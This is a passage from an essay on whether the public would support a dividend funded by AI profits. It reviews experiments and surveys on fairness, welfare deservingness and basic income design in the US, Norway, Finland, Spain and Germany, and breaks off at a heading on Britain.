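Large cash windfalls can also make people generous. Healthcare Economist, a blog, describes an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries. On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. However, much of that total may have gone to family and friends, and recipients could choose whom to help, while voters deciding on an unconditional dividend would have to pay everyone.

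### Three views of fair pay

In a dictator game, the player who divides the money keeps whatever he doesn't give away, so it is hard to tell his idea of fairness from his wish to keep the money. Alexander Cappelen and his co-authors tried to separate the two in an experiment published in 2007. Norwegian students chose how much to invest and received a high or low rate of return at random. Paired students then proposed how to divide what they had jointly produced. From the proposals, the economists estimated that about 44% of players considered an equal split fair, 38% wanted to reward investment but not a lucky rate of return, and 18% thought each player should keep what he had produced.

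In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) studied how people divide money when they have no personal stake. They recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, broadly representative of their countries in age, gender and region, as "spectators". Each spectator decided how much two online workers who had completed the same assignment would actually be paid. One worker started with $6 and the other with nothing, and the spectator could move any whole number of dollars between them.

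Each spectator faced one of three situations, chosen at random. In the first, a lottery had decided which worker got the $6. In the second, the more productive worker had got it. In the third, a lottery had again decided, but redistribution took two dollars from the lucky worker for every dollar it gave the other.

| Spectators who gave both workers the same | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
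| Lottery decided pay | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Productivity decided pay | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Lottery decided pay, redistribution wasteful | 58.1% | 76.0% |

In both countries, the source of the inequality strongly affected how spectators divided the pay, while the waste had almost no effect. Americans left more inequality than Norwegians in all three situations. The average Gini coefficient for the two workers' pay was 0.43 among American spectators and 0.24 among Norwegians. This difference between the countries was larger than the difference between conservatives and everyone else within either country.

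Almås and colleagues use these choices to estimate how many people hold each of three views. An egalitarian wants equal pay even if one worker was more productive. A meritocrat accepts inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck. A libertarian, in their sense, lets the workers keep whatever they started with, including lottery winnings. They estimate that 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians are meritocrats, a difference that is not statistically significant. The countries differ mainly in their shares of libertarians (29.4% of Americans and 13.8% of Norwegians) and egalitarians (15.3% of Americans and 35.6% of Norwegians). Each spectator made only one choice, so these figures come from comparing groups and cannot show which view a given person holds.

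The spectators' choices appear to reflect their political opinions. Those who left more inequality between the workers were also more opposed to equalising incomes in society. In a follow-up study, 73% of Americans and 68% of Norwegians said their view of a fair income distribution was very or moderately important to how they voted.

The people who run and finance companies may judge differently from the public. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) found that American MBA students, given similar decisions, chose more unequal pay than the average American does. If these students go on to run companies or advise governments, their views could have disproportionate influence.

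A majority in both countries split unearned lottery money equally, even when this destroyed some of it. This seems encouraging for an AI dividend, but both workers had done the job, so the equal splits show how people treat equally deserving workers with different luck. They don't show whether spectators would have given $3 to someone who chose not to work. Spectators also lost nothing by being generous, whereas a voter might prefer that the money fund a tax cut for himself.

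### Income earned with AI

Experimenters have begun to study how people judge income when AI did some of the work. In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, Vesely and Amaris (2025) asked 750 participants to choose their preferred income distributions in a series of scenarios. The use of AI could explain differences in people's initial incomes in some scenarios but not in others. Participants preferred more equal distributions when AI could explain the differences. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the effect by trying many comparisons.

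The shift was modest, and Vesely and Amaris conclude that on its own it does not indicate a need to fundamentally restructure redistributive policies. They also explored whether the shift varied with participants' experience of AI, expectations about AI's economic effects, or politics.

A modest average shift could mean that most people regard income from AI as slightly less deserved than other income, or that a minority regard it as wholly undeserved while everyone else sees no difference. A campaign for a dividend would need different arguments in each case. The scenarios also concern people who gain by using AI, and who should get the profits of the companies that own it is a rather different question. Respondents also give up no money when they choose between distributions in a scenario.

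Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to act on their disapproval. Online workers counted emojis in five grids and earned a bonus of up to £1. Some could click a button to see the correct answer from Google's Gemini. Then 491 people, in a sample designed to represent the British population, each received 40p and could spend some of it, with no gain to themselves, to reduce the bonus of a worker who had got every answer right. Each penny spent removed five from the worker, so 20p wiped out the whole bonus.

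Participants destroyed an average of about 10% of the bonuses of workers who had no access to AI. For workers with access, the average rose steadily with the number of grids on which they used it, from about 10% for workers who never used it to 36% for those who used it on all five. Participants who rated AI users as lazier also tended to destroy more of those users' bonuses.

Participants paid little for this spite, about 7p to destroy 36% of a bonus. Half of them destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus even when the worker had relied entirely on AI, so a harsher minority pulled up the average. Each participant also judged workers at every level of AI use, which may have drawn attention to the differences between them. The pattern held when Niszczota and Grützner looked only at each participant's first block of decisions, although most of those blocks still contained several levels of AI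 use.

In this experiment, the workers who used AI took nothing from the people who punished them, and there was no common pot to divide. Some people apparently object to money that comes without effort even when nobody else is worse off, so wealth produced by machines may not end complaints about idleness.

A dividend may meet less disapproval than the unearned pay in the emoji-counting experiment. Some participants in that experiment received the same pay for clicking a button that others received for counting, so they looked like people claiming a reward for work they had not done. Dividend recipients would make no such claim, because they would receive the money on the same terms whether or not they worked. People might even disapprove of AI companies and their shareholders instead, and become more supportive of taxing them. No one has yet shown which of these reactions would be stronger.

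The type of work may also matter. *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work* (Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of an experiment in which spectators redistribute €6 between two workers, as in the comparison of Americans and Norwegians. The workers either count zeros in a grid or write a short children's story about space, with or without a chatbot. The researchers predict that AI will make spectators redistribute more in the story task, where it may look like cheating, but not in the counting task, where it may look like a useful tool. The British results cast doubt on the second prediction, because people there punished the use of AI even for the routine task of counting emojis.

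Wider use of AI could make people more tolerant of those who earn money with it and less willing to share the proceeds. In the emoji experiment, punishment rose less steeply with AI use among participants who regularly used language models themselves. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that people in Western Europe whose occupations are more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution and more supportive of the mainstream right. They may expect to gain from AI or see what they produce with it as their own achievement.

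### Whether AI output is a windfall

Researchers control where the money comes from in these experiments, so a spectator who reads that a lottery decided the workers' pay has no reason to doubt it. But people disagree about the origin of AI profits. One can see them as a windfall from machines, as a reward for founders and investors, or as the product of everyone whose writing and data went into the systems. The table shows what each description would imply for people with each of the three views of fairness.

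| Main source of AI profits | Egalitarian | Meritocrat | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Equal shares | Equal shares | Owners keep them |
| The work and risk of founders and investors | Equal shares | Larger shares for founders and investors | Owners keep them |
| Everyone's writing and data | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to contribution | Owners keep them, unless they took the material without permission |

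Whether AI profits are described as luck or as earned matters most to meritocrats, who are the largest group in both the United States and Norway. Egalitarians favour equal shares either way, but they are too few to win a vote alone in either country. If voters behaved like the spectators, a narrow majority of Americans would support an equal split when the profits were described as luck, but only about 15% would when they were described as earned. This is only an illustration, because voters would be dividing far more than $6 and would have to include people who do not work.

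AI profits can be seen as a windfall because they may far exceed anything the owners did to earn them. A shareholder who bought at the right moment, or inherited the shares, may have contributed very little. But the money in a laboratory experiment has no owner until the experimenter hands it out, while AI profits belong to a company from the start. The company's investors can reply that they put up money when failure was likely, and that others lost everything on similar bets. People who look only at the winners will underestimate the risk they took.

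Cappelen's 2007 experiment suggests a compromise. The players who wanted to reward investment but not a lucky rate of return would presumably let AI investors keep an ordinary return, perhaps with something extra for the risk, and share the rest. A tax on exceptionally high profits would roughly do this. Everyone in the experiment could see which part of the return was luck, but in a real company skill, timing and market power are mixed together, and investors have an incentive to attribute the whole return to skill.

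When James Talarico demands "royalty checks", he treats AI profits as the product of everyone's writing and data. But royalties normally depend on how much a person contributed and how valuable it was. On that basis, a prolific programmer should get more than someone who rarely goes online, and a child born after the model was trained should get nothing. People abroad whose work went into the data would also have a claim, but a dividend limited to one country's residents would pay them nothing.

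Supporters of equal payments could answer that nobody can trace the value of each contribution, so equal shares are the fairest practical rule. They could also use the common-inheritance argument, which doesn't require checking who wrote what. But a meritocrat may find that argument less persuasive than the argument for a royalty, because the payment would no longer reward anything the recipient did.

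## Survey experiments on who deserves welfare

Voters have argued for decades about paying people who do not work, so researchers know much more about attitudes to welfare than about attitudes to AI profits. Fong and colleagues use the research on welfare attitudes to argue that strong reciprocity explains why people support the welfare state and why they come to oppose it when recipients seem able but unwilling to work.

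Economists have more often assumed that people vote for whatever level of redistribution makes them richest. If so, support would fall steadily as income rises, but many people don't fit this pattern. In a 1998 Gallup survey, 67% of Americans with household incomes of at least $150,000 who expected their lives to improve said the government should do everything possible to help the poor. Among people living on under $10,000 who expected no improvement, 23% said the poor should help themselves, although this group contained only about 80 people.

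### Beliefs about effort

Fong and her co-authors combined five of the Gallup questions into a scale of support for redistribution, and controlled for respondents' income, race, sex, education, age and worries about bills. People who blamed poverty on bad luck alone scored 0.50 standard deviations higher than people who blamed it on lack of effort alone. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) The highest and lowest income groups differed by almost as much, 0.47, so self-interest matters too. In a 1989 survey of 12 European countries, beliefs mattered far more than income. Respondents who blamed poverty on laziness were 0.42 standard deviations less concerned about it than everyone else, while the richest and poorest quarters differed by less than a quarter as much.

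Beliefs about luck and effort might reflect self-interest. People whose incomes vary a lot from year to year could see poverty as bad luck and also want redistribution as insurance against it. To check this, Fong and her co-authors looked separately at well-off people who expected to do even better and at poor people. In each group, these beliefs still predicted support for redistribution, while the measures of self-interest did not.

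Americans who blamed poverty on lack of effort were more willing than others to spend on defence. If they opposed welfare because they feared that taxes discourage effort, they should have opposed defence spending too. However, conservatives may tend both to blame poverty on lack of effort and to support defence spending. Surveys like these can show that two opinions go together, but not that one causes the other.

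Varying the words of a question gives firmer evidence. In one survey, 41% of respondents asked about "welfare" said the government spent too much on it, and 25% said too little. When interviewers asked others about "assistance for the poor", 11% said too much and 64% said too little. Fong and her co-authors think that "welfare" makes people picture able-bodied adults who would rather not work.

People can dislike welfare without wanting to pay less for it. In a 1995 survey by Public Agenda, a research organisation, 65% of Americans said the most upsetting thing about welfare was that it encouraged the wrong lifestyle and values, while 14% said it was the cost. Of nine possible reforms, cutting benefits was the least popular. Welfare recipients largely agreed with everyone else. 64% of them thought other recipients abused the system, for example by not looking for work, rather than cheated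 it by collecting several benefits at once, while 11% thought the reverse. People with these opinions would probably rather add a work requirement to a dividend than shrink it.

Fong and her co-authors suspect that the public will consider any programme unfair if it pays people regardless of what they contribute, even if few recipients free ride and the rest are otherwise deserving. This prediction would apply to an unconditional AI dividend. But the surveys Fong and her co-authors rely on asked about payments to the poor, which most respondents did not expect to receive.

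Critics questioned the theory in a forum on Bowles and Gintis's essay. Robert Haveman wondered whether far-sighted self-interest could explain the same opinions. Bowles and Gintis replied in Boston Review that such self-interest could not account for people who enforce norms at their own expense. But they conceded that they had "not produced the smoking gun" to connect reciprocity with the rise of anti-welfare feeling.

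The political scientist Martin Gilens saw little sign that Americans wanted to punish the poor. Bowles and Gintis answered that people want to punish certain behaviour, and readily forgive those who change. That may be true, but it makes their theory of reciprocity harder to test, since both harshness and leniency towards the poor would count as evidence for it.

### A minimum for everyone

In their Boston Review essay, Bowles and Gintis describe a second motive, "basic needs generosity", an almost unconditional willingness to make sure that others have a minimum to live on. In a 1991 poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans agreed that the government should guarantee every citizen enough to eat and a place to sleep. In 1995, 89% supported a work requirement for people on welfare. With majorities that large, many people must have held both views.

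They also cite an experiment by the political scientists Joe Oppenheimer and Norm Frohlich, in which 28 groups did paid tasks and chose beforehand how to share the earnings. By far the most popular rule gave every member a minimum income, regardless of output, and taxed the more productive members to pay for it. Members didn't yet know how well they would do, so some may have chosen the rule as insurance against earning little. But the most productive members also supported it, and grew more satisfied with it over repeated rounds, even though they could see it was costing them money.

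The experimental economists McCabe and Smith, in *Who Do You Trust*, accept that such results are consistent with support for a minimal safety net but deny that they show a general commitment to equality. Bowles and Gintis largely agree about the facts but reject the further claim that the government should not be involved in relieving poverty. Their reason is that people cannot buy private insurance on their future income.

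The size of an AI dividend may therefore affect how people judge it. Basic needs generosity could lead people to support a payment that keeps others fed and housed, but a payment that lets a healthy adult live comfortably without working would need some other justification. People also show this generosity most readily when the help is food, medical care or housing, whereas a dividend is cash.

### Five criteria

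People consider more than laziness when they judge who deserves welfare. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed five criteria, which researchers often call CARIN after their initials.

| Criterion | Seems more deserving | Seems less deserving |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's need | A clerk whose employer suddenly went bankrupt | A clerk who resigned out of boredom |
| Attitude | A claimant who is grateful and follows the rules | A claimant who is rude and misses appointments |
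| Reciprocity | Someone who has worked and paid taxes for 30 years | Someone who could have worked but never has |
| Identity | A fellow citizen from the same town | A foreigner who has just arrived |
| Need | A parent with no savings | A single person with a large inheritance |

Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*, report that van Oorschot found the same ranking across European countries. People saw the old as most deserving, then ill or disabled people, then unemployed people, and immigrants last. The criteria explain this order fairly well. Nobody chooses to grow old, and most old people have worked. Illness is rarely a choice either, but an unemployed person might be able to find a job by trying harder, and immigrants can fall short on both identity and past contributions.

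A working-age adult who lived on a dividend would probably start near the unemployed in this ranking, then move up or down depending on what people knew or imagined about him. The criteria overlap, because a long work record counts as a past contribution and also suggests that he did not choose to stop working.

### One lazy man and one unlucky man

The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his co-authors argue that people use a mental shortcut to judge who deserves help, looking for signs that a person would return it if he could and quickly suspecting cheaters. If this is right, even a little information about a recipient's effort should change opinions a lot.

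*Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) describes a test on nationally representative samples of about 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Danes. Each respondent read one of three randomly chosen descriptions of a man on social welfare. The first gave no other details about him. In the second, he had always had a job until a work-related injury and was very motivated to find another. In the third, he was clearly lazy and couldn't be bothered to look for work. Respondents then said whether eligibility rules should be stricter for people like him.

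When they knew only that the man was on welfare, Americans favoured stricter rules more than Danes did. They were also more likely to associate welfare with laziness, while Danes tended to think of bad luck. Once respondents read that the man was unlucky or lazy, the difference between the countries was no longer statistically significant. Respondents in both countries wanted to help the unlucky man, who had been injured, and reacted strongly against the lazy one.

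The experiment suggests that Americans and Danes disagree less about whom to help than about who welfare recipients are. But about 330 people read each description in each country, so a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would usually have gone undetected, and the two publics may agree less closely than the title implies. The descriptions also varied several things at once. The injured man had lost his job through no fault of his own, had a good work record and wanted to work again. He therefore seemed deserving on grounds of both control and reciprocity, and the results don't show which mattered more. This matters for a dividend because someone could lose his job to AI through no fault of his own and then decide not to look for another.

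Aarøe told Aarhus University that politicians can easily have a big effect on attitudes by calling people on welfare "lazy" or "unlucky". But in a real campaign, voters would hear both descriptions. Supporters of a dividend would talk about a translator who had lost her job to software, while opponents would point to someone who spent the money on video games. An experiment in which each person reads only one description cannot show which would influence voters more when they hear both.

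### Race and the suspicion of idleness

Beliefs about who is lazy also come from prejudice. In *Why Americans Hate Welfare*, Gilens argues that race-based opposition to welfare among most white Americans comes from a perception that black people, as a group, are not committed to the work ethic. *Americans Hate Welfare*, a review of the book in The American Prospect, sums up his explanation in one word, "race".

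Fong and her co-authors accept much of this. White respondents to the Gallup survey supported redistribution less than others did, and the difference grew when the analysis left out beliefs about luck and effort, as one would expect if race affected support partly through those beliefs. Fong and her co-authors also cite Erzo Luttmer's finding that Americans oppose welfare more when a larger share of the recipients in their neighbourhood belong to another race. They argue that this is compatible with reciprocity, because people are quicker to blame outsiders for their own misfortunes. But two voters who object equally to free riding can then reach different conclusions about the same claimant if only one of them shares his race.

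Susan Mayer, another contributor to the Boston Review forum, showed how such judgements had worked in practice. In the early twentieth century, American mothers' pensions went to widows and abandoned wives whose homes local social workers considered suitable. Many southern communities excluded black mothers. Others cut them off in summer, when local leaders thought it fair for black mothers, but not white ones, to work in the fields. Mayer concluded that reciprocity works best in small groups of similar people, but that such groups are often the wrong ones to decide who gets help. Bowles and Gintis took the danger seriously, but replied that campaigners since the seventeenth century had used the language of reciprocity to extend rights to more people.

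In *Bad Behavior*, the economist Nancy Folbre objected that Bowles and Gintis wrote about mothers who had children outside marriage but not about fathers who avoided responsibility for them. They replied that they were reporting public disapproval, not endorsing it. This answers the charge of prejudice, but not her point that the public looks for free riders in some places and overlooks them in others. For example, a shareholder who lives on company dividends does no more work than someone who lives on an AI dividend, but may attract much less suspicion.

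### Judging a person and judging a policy

People may sympathize with an individual without supporting a policy that would help him. *Automation versus openness*, a study of public opinion in Spain, examined both attitudes. In one experiment, respondents chose which of two unemployed people should have priority for a monthly payment with no time limit. The descriptions randomly varied each person's age, sex, education, income and reason for losing the job. The study compares the payment to a basic income, although the question described a benefit for people with low incomes.

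According to *Automation versus openness*, respondents favoured people who had lost their jobs through illness most and those who had lost them through low productivity least. People who had lost their jobs to technology were on average 20 percentage points more likely to be selected than those in the low-productivity group. But people whose jobs had moved abroad, or whose company had closed because of bad management, were about as likely to be selected as those replaced by technology. Respondents seem to have considered whether the job loss was the worker's fault, and cared little whether technology or bad management had caused it.

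The other experiment described a firm that closed and replaced its workers. About 57% of respondents supported compensating the workers and 79% supported retraining them, and neither figure changed significantly when the replacements were robots instead of people. Support for stopping the firm rose from 48% when it moved within Spain to 55% when it hired Portuguese workers and 57% when it hired Chinese workers. Replacement by robots made no clear difference to this support.

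These results conflict less than they seem to. Every version of the second experiment described workers who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own, so respondents had no reason to find those replaced by robots more deserving. Still, a government could not assume that automation would increase support for compensation just because the public sympathised with the workers.

Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, also found that Americans considered workers replaced by technology less at fault than those replaced by other domestic workers, which increased support for giving them benefits. But Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that a story about automation did not make Americans more supportive of government intervention. Her respondents did not see automation as particularly unfair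 and thought that firms were justified in automating. People can therefore excuse displaced workers without blaming the companies that replaced them, but support for a dividend funded by a tax on AI companies may depend on both excusing the workers and blaming the companies.

Even people who want the government to act may do little about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among respondents who read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a pessimistic statement about lost jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Support for redistribution, which included universal income, unemployment benefits and minimum wages, rose only a little, and by a similar amount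 whether the statement was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced. Almost 43% of the full sample said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and co-authors (2025), in which workers watched a video of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Taxing companies for automation may therefore win public support more easily than paying out the money.

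### When AI takes the job

If AI removes a large share of jobs, people without work should seem unlucky rather than lazy. Evidence from recessions provides some support for this. Bowles and Gintis cite Gilens's observation that during recessions Americans are less likely to attribute poverty to lack of effort and more likely to support programmes that help the poor.

The pandemic provides a second case, since governments closed many workplaces. Crabtree and Wehde (2022), in *Who deserves what and why during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, surveyed 1,650 Americans in the spring of 2021. Half rated how deserving recipients of traditional welfare were, and half rated recipients of pandemic benefits such as stimulus cheques, on a scale from 1 to 6 where higher numbers meant more deserving.

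| Average rating | Traditional welfare | Pandemic benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Control (not to blame) | 3.99 | 4.43 |
| Attitude (grateful) | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| Reciprocity (contributes) | 3.10 | 3.36 |
| Identity (like me) | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Respondents rated recipients of pandemic benefits more favourably on every criterion, but the difference on control was only about a third of a standard deviation. Recipients' reciprocity ratings were still below the midpoint of 3.5, although stimulus cheques had gone to a very large part of the population, including many taxpayers. Respondents could excuse people for needing the money and still doubt that they contributed.

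The survey compared two kinds of programme at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the pandemic made Americans kinder to people on traditional welfare. Crabtree and Wehde cite research in which judgements seemed to become more generous in Australia and Canada, while Germans continued to attach conditions to their support.

Job losses from AI may not draw the same sympathy as those from a recession or a pandemic. Both hit suddenly, and people expected them to end. AI could remove jobs one firm at a time while other people earn more by using it. Some of those affected will never have had a job. A graduate whom nobody hires has no closed factory to point to and no work record, so people may rate her poorly on control and reciprocity even though she is not at fault.

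Diessner and colleagues found that Americans already have less sympathy for unemployed graduates than for other unemployed workers. In October 2024 they showed 3,916 people pairs of recently unemployed workers who had previously worked full-time for the same income, and asked which should get more help from the government. Respondents were 10 percentage points less likely to choose a worker who had a university degree. The effect was larger among respondents who thought graduates would find new jobs more easily, and among those who first read that computer technology had helped graduates and harmed other workers.

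These respondents considered how easily someone could find another job as well as how he had lost his last one. If AI does the work of analysts and programmers, graduates may struggle to find new jobs long before the public notices. Nearly 37% of unemployed Americans already had a four-year degree at the start of 2026, partly because so many people now go to university.

The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) describes research by Matthias Haslberger and an international team on how exposure to generative AI affects what people want from the state. The researchers argue that people may expect AI to benefit them personally but disrupt society as a whole, and therefore want the government to help those who suffer through no fault of their own. This again makes support depend on fault, so it gives people less reason to help someone who could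 work but would rather not.

A dividend could also make more people jobless by choice. If four of 100 working-age people do not want a job and four cannot find one, half of the jobless are unwilling to work. If AI then removes 12 jobs, only four of the 20 jobless people are unwilling, and a stranger could reasonably assume that any one of them was unlucky. But if a dividend then leads ten workers to quit, and ten people who want to work replace them, there are still 20 jobless people, but 14 of them do not want a job. The dividend has helped both the people who quit and those who replaced them, yet the jobless as a group would look lazier than before.

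The size of this effect depends on how many people would quit. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey in which most workers said they would leave their jobs if a guaranteed income fully replaced their pay, while 20% said they would stay even if it gave them 120% of their pay. Presumably far fewer would quit for a dividend that replaced only part of their pay, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. But if support depends on distinguishing people who can't work from people who won't, the state will have to check more people as AI reduces what they can earn. Van Parijs raised this prospect in *Fairness* and found it unattractive.

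How voters judge people who quit their jobs may depend on what those people do next. Among workers who valued their jobs for the work itself, 57% would spend their time volunteering or caring for others, while 79% of those who worked mainly for the money would choose leisure or travel. Teles pointed out in the Boston Review forum that ideas about what counts as a service to society can change. Supporters of mothers' pensions had compared mothers to veterans and government employees, but by the 1960s Americans had come to see a similar arrangement as dependency. Another contributor to the forum noted that the public's sense of justice changed profoundly during the civil rights movement, and doubted that a fixed human nature held such changes back.

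Bowles and Gintis agreed that people can redefine what they owe each other, but thought some moral rules were much easier to accept than others. They expected the public to keep rejecting Van Parijs's idea that society should feed people who spend their days surfing.

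## Choice experiments on how to design a basic income

If the public will never agree to support people who choose not to work, a basic income should lose support once people learn that recipients need not work. An ordinary poll cannot test this well because someone who rejects a basic income may dislike the missing work requirement, the payments to the rich or the tax that funds them. A conjoint experiment separates these reasons. Researchers describe policies as short lists of features, such as the amount, the recipients, their duties and the source of the money, and randomly vary each feature. Respondents choose between two policies, rate them, or do both. Because the features are random, the unconditional schemes are on average as generous and as well funded as the others, so a consistent gap in their ratings must come from the missing condition. A vignette experiment uses the same method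 but usually presents each policy as a paragraph of text.

### Reading the estimates

Suppose an experiment varies only two features, and respondents rate the four possible schemes out of 10.

| Average rating | Tax on the rich | Tax on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No work condition | 6 | 4 |
| Recipients must look for work | 7 | 4 |

If all four schemes appear equally often, the unconditional ones average 5 and the conditional ones 5.5. Each of these is a marginal mean, the average rating of all schemes that share one feature, whatever their other features. The difference of 0.5 is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which measures the effect of replacing one version of a feature with another, averaged over everything else in the experiment. When respondents choose between schemes instead of rating them, the AMCE is a change in probability, so a value of 0.1 means respondents choose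 schemes with that feature 10 percentage points more often.

The 0.5 is an average. The work condition adds one point when the rich pay and nothing when everyone pays, so the average depends on the mix of schemes. If three-quarters of the schemes taxed the rich, it would be 0.75, even though nobody had changed their mind. Two experiments can thus find different effects in the same population simply because they offered different alternatives.

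A feature can raise a scheme's average rating even if most people don't prefer it. If a work condition raises one person's rating by five points and lowers two other people's by one point each, the average goes up by a point, even though two of the three like the scheme less. A small group that feels strongly about idleness could produce this pattern.

### Finland and Spain

*What's not to like?* (Rincón, Vlandas and Hiilamo, 2021) and *The Paradox of Universality* (Rincón García, 2021) report experiments with the same design, the first in Finland and the second in Spain. In March 2019 a polling company recruited about 1,000 people online in each country. Respondents saw four pairs of schemes, chose one from each pair, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each scheme. After the researchers removed people who had rushed, left tasks unfinished or contradicted themselves,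 653 Finns and 748 Spaniards remained.

The schemes varied in six ways:

- who received the money: everyone, people in need, or families with children
- whether recipients had to be citizens or only residents
- what recipients had to do
- whether the money went to individuals or households
- the amount, which in Finland ranged from €200 to €1,500
- how the government would pay for it

Finns seemed to mind the lack of conditions. They gave unconditional schemes an average rating of 4.49, compared with 4.66 for schemes for people who were looking for work or unable to work. But they rated schemes that required training, education or community work lower still, at 4.17. They did not rate payments to everyone significantly lower than payments to people in need. Spaniards did, giving them 4.17 and 4.48 respectively, so they seemed to mind paying people who did not need the money. Their rating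 of unconditional schemes, 4.24, did not differ significantly from their ratings of schemes with conditions.

The Finnish result gives reciprocity only weak support. The difference between 4.49 and 4.66 is about a sixth of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. The difference was not statistically significant when Rincón and colleagues analyzed people's choices between schemes instead of their ratings, or when they used only the first two pairs to rule out fatigue.

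Both categories also combine different things. Before the analysis, the researchers merged schemes with no conditions with schemes only for people who were unemployed and not looking for a job. The second kind pays only people who look like free riders, so it may have lowered the average for unconditional payments. The more popular category combines a duty, looking for work, with a reason to be excused from that duty, being unable to work. Some Finns may have been expressing sympathy for ill people rather than a wish to make healthy people look for jobs.

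Rincón and colleagues infer from the low average rating of 4.17 that a basic income would be more popular than Atkinson's participation income, which requires a socially useful activity. But most of the schemes included in that average paid only people in need or families, whereas a participation income is open to everyone. When the researchers looked at the first two pairs alone, respondents liked payments to everyone more if they required such an activity than if they had no conditions. That comparison uses only a small part of the data, so the experiment doesn't settle which of the two policies Finns would prefer.

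The Spanish objection to universality has little to do with idleness, since a means test excludes a rich person who works hard and includes a poor person who does not. *Who's in for no strings* (Rincón García, 2024) analysed the Spanish data by income, job status and political views. People on low incomes preferred schemes for people in need to schemes for everyone, but were no keener on schemes with work conditions. Left-wing respondents showed the same pattern. Employed people also preferred payments based on need, while unemployed people had no clear preference.

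A universal payment can still help the poor more than the rich if the rich pay most of the tax. Left-wing Spaniards seem to have taken this into account, since they rated universal and means-tested payments about equally when higher taxes on top incomes or capital funded the scheme. Right-wing respondents preferred the universal payment when cuts to universal services such as health and education funded it. A politician could therefore win support for a universal payment from either side, but would have to promise each side different funding.

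### Who pays

In both countries, the source of the money affected support more than the conditions did. Spaniards rated schemes 5.09 on average when a tax on the highest incomes paid for them and 4.0 when cuts to health, education or pensions did. That difference is more than three times the gap between their ratings of payments to people in need and payments to everyone. In Finland, too, a tax on the highest incomes was the most popular feature of any kind, at 4.96.

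Finns' views on who should receive the money also depended on who paid for it. Schemes for people in need had an average rating of only 4.39 overall, but 5.27 when high earners paid for them, which Rincón and colleagues call a "Robin Hood" effect. But for payments to everyone, Finns preferred raising income tax for everyone to raising it only for high earners. The researchers interpret this as a feeling that if everybody receives the money, everybody should help pay for it.

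That feeling resembles conditional cooperation and could be a problem for a dividend that comes entirely from AI profits. When everyone pays the tax, recipients can point to their own contribution, however small, but if companies pay for everything, recipients have to argue that they were already owed the money.

But Finns also gave above-average ratings to universal payments funded by taxes on companies and capital, so support apparently doesn't depend on everybody contributing. These taxes included one on technology, which makes this the closest of these tests to an AI dividend. The published averages don't separate that tax from those on company profits, capital income and transactions between banks.

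Respondents were not told how high any of these taxes would be or whether they would raise enough money, which makes it easy to support a tax on somebody else. The results show which sources of money people find most acceptable, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people would accept the tax rates needed to fund a basic income.

Finns rated payments above the poverty line no lower than payments that just covered living costs, which suggests that their generosity was not limited to basic needs. The smallest amount, €200, lowered support in both Finland and Spain. A dividend that began as a token payment, in the hope of growing later, might therefore struggle to win support at the start.

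### Germany

In *Between ideology and self-interest*, Busemeyer and Rinscheid (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the reciprocity theory. In August 2022, they asked 4,500 people in Germany to rate three randomly assembled basic income schemes each from 0 to 10. The schemes varied in five ways, with 576 possible combinations. Respondents liked unconditional schemes best. Support was lower for schemes that required recipients to be unemployed or looking for work, and for schemes that required them to do training or voluntary work.

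Busemeyer and Rinscheid had predicted the opposite. German social insurance ties benefits closely to a person's employment record, and most earlier experiments, including ones in Belgium and the Netherlands, had found that conditions increase support. The German result is an exception, though it comes from a larger sample than the Finnish, Spanish or British experiments used.

Support also rose with the amount, up to €1,200 but no further at €1,600. A tax on the rich was by far the most popular way to fund the scheme, and a higher value-added tax, which all shoppers pay, was the least popular. From these results, Busemeyer and Rinscheid predict that 61% of respondents would support a scheme with all the most popular features and 26% would support one with all the least popular. In the European Social Survey of 2016, which described only one standard version, 45% of Germans supported a basic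 income. Reporting that figure as the level of support for "basic income" therefore leaves out how much support depends on the details.

Busemeyer and Rinscheid suggest that the dislike of conditions stems from the Hartz reforms, which in 2005 introduced stricter duties for unemployed Germans and became a symbol of insecure work. Many people may now associate conditions with humiliation at the job centre. In support of this, people on low incomes reacted more negatively to conditions than richer people did, and unemployed respondents reacted especially strongly to at least two of the three conditions. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from self-interest. People who expect to need a benefit have good reason to want it without conditions, so self-interest would produce the same pattern in a country that had never had such reforms.

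A simpler explanation may be that respondents marked down the scheme for unemployed people because it excluded most of them, not because they disliked making others look for work. Only about 5% of respondents were unemployed. The training and volunteering conditions might also have put off pensioners, but older and younger respondents reacted to conditions in much the same way, which counts against that explanation.

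The introduction to the questions may also have mattered. It presented the options as different versions of a "universal basic income", so respondents who then read that recipients had to volunteer might have thought that the scheme contradicted its name. Finns and Spaniards compared "income proposals", a broader label that would not have seemed to conflict with such a condition.

### Britain

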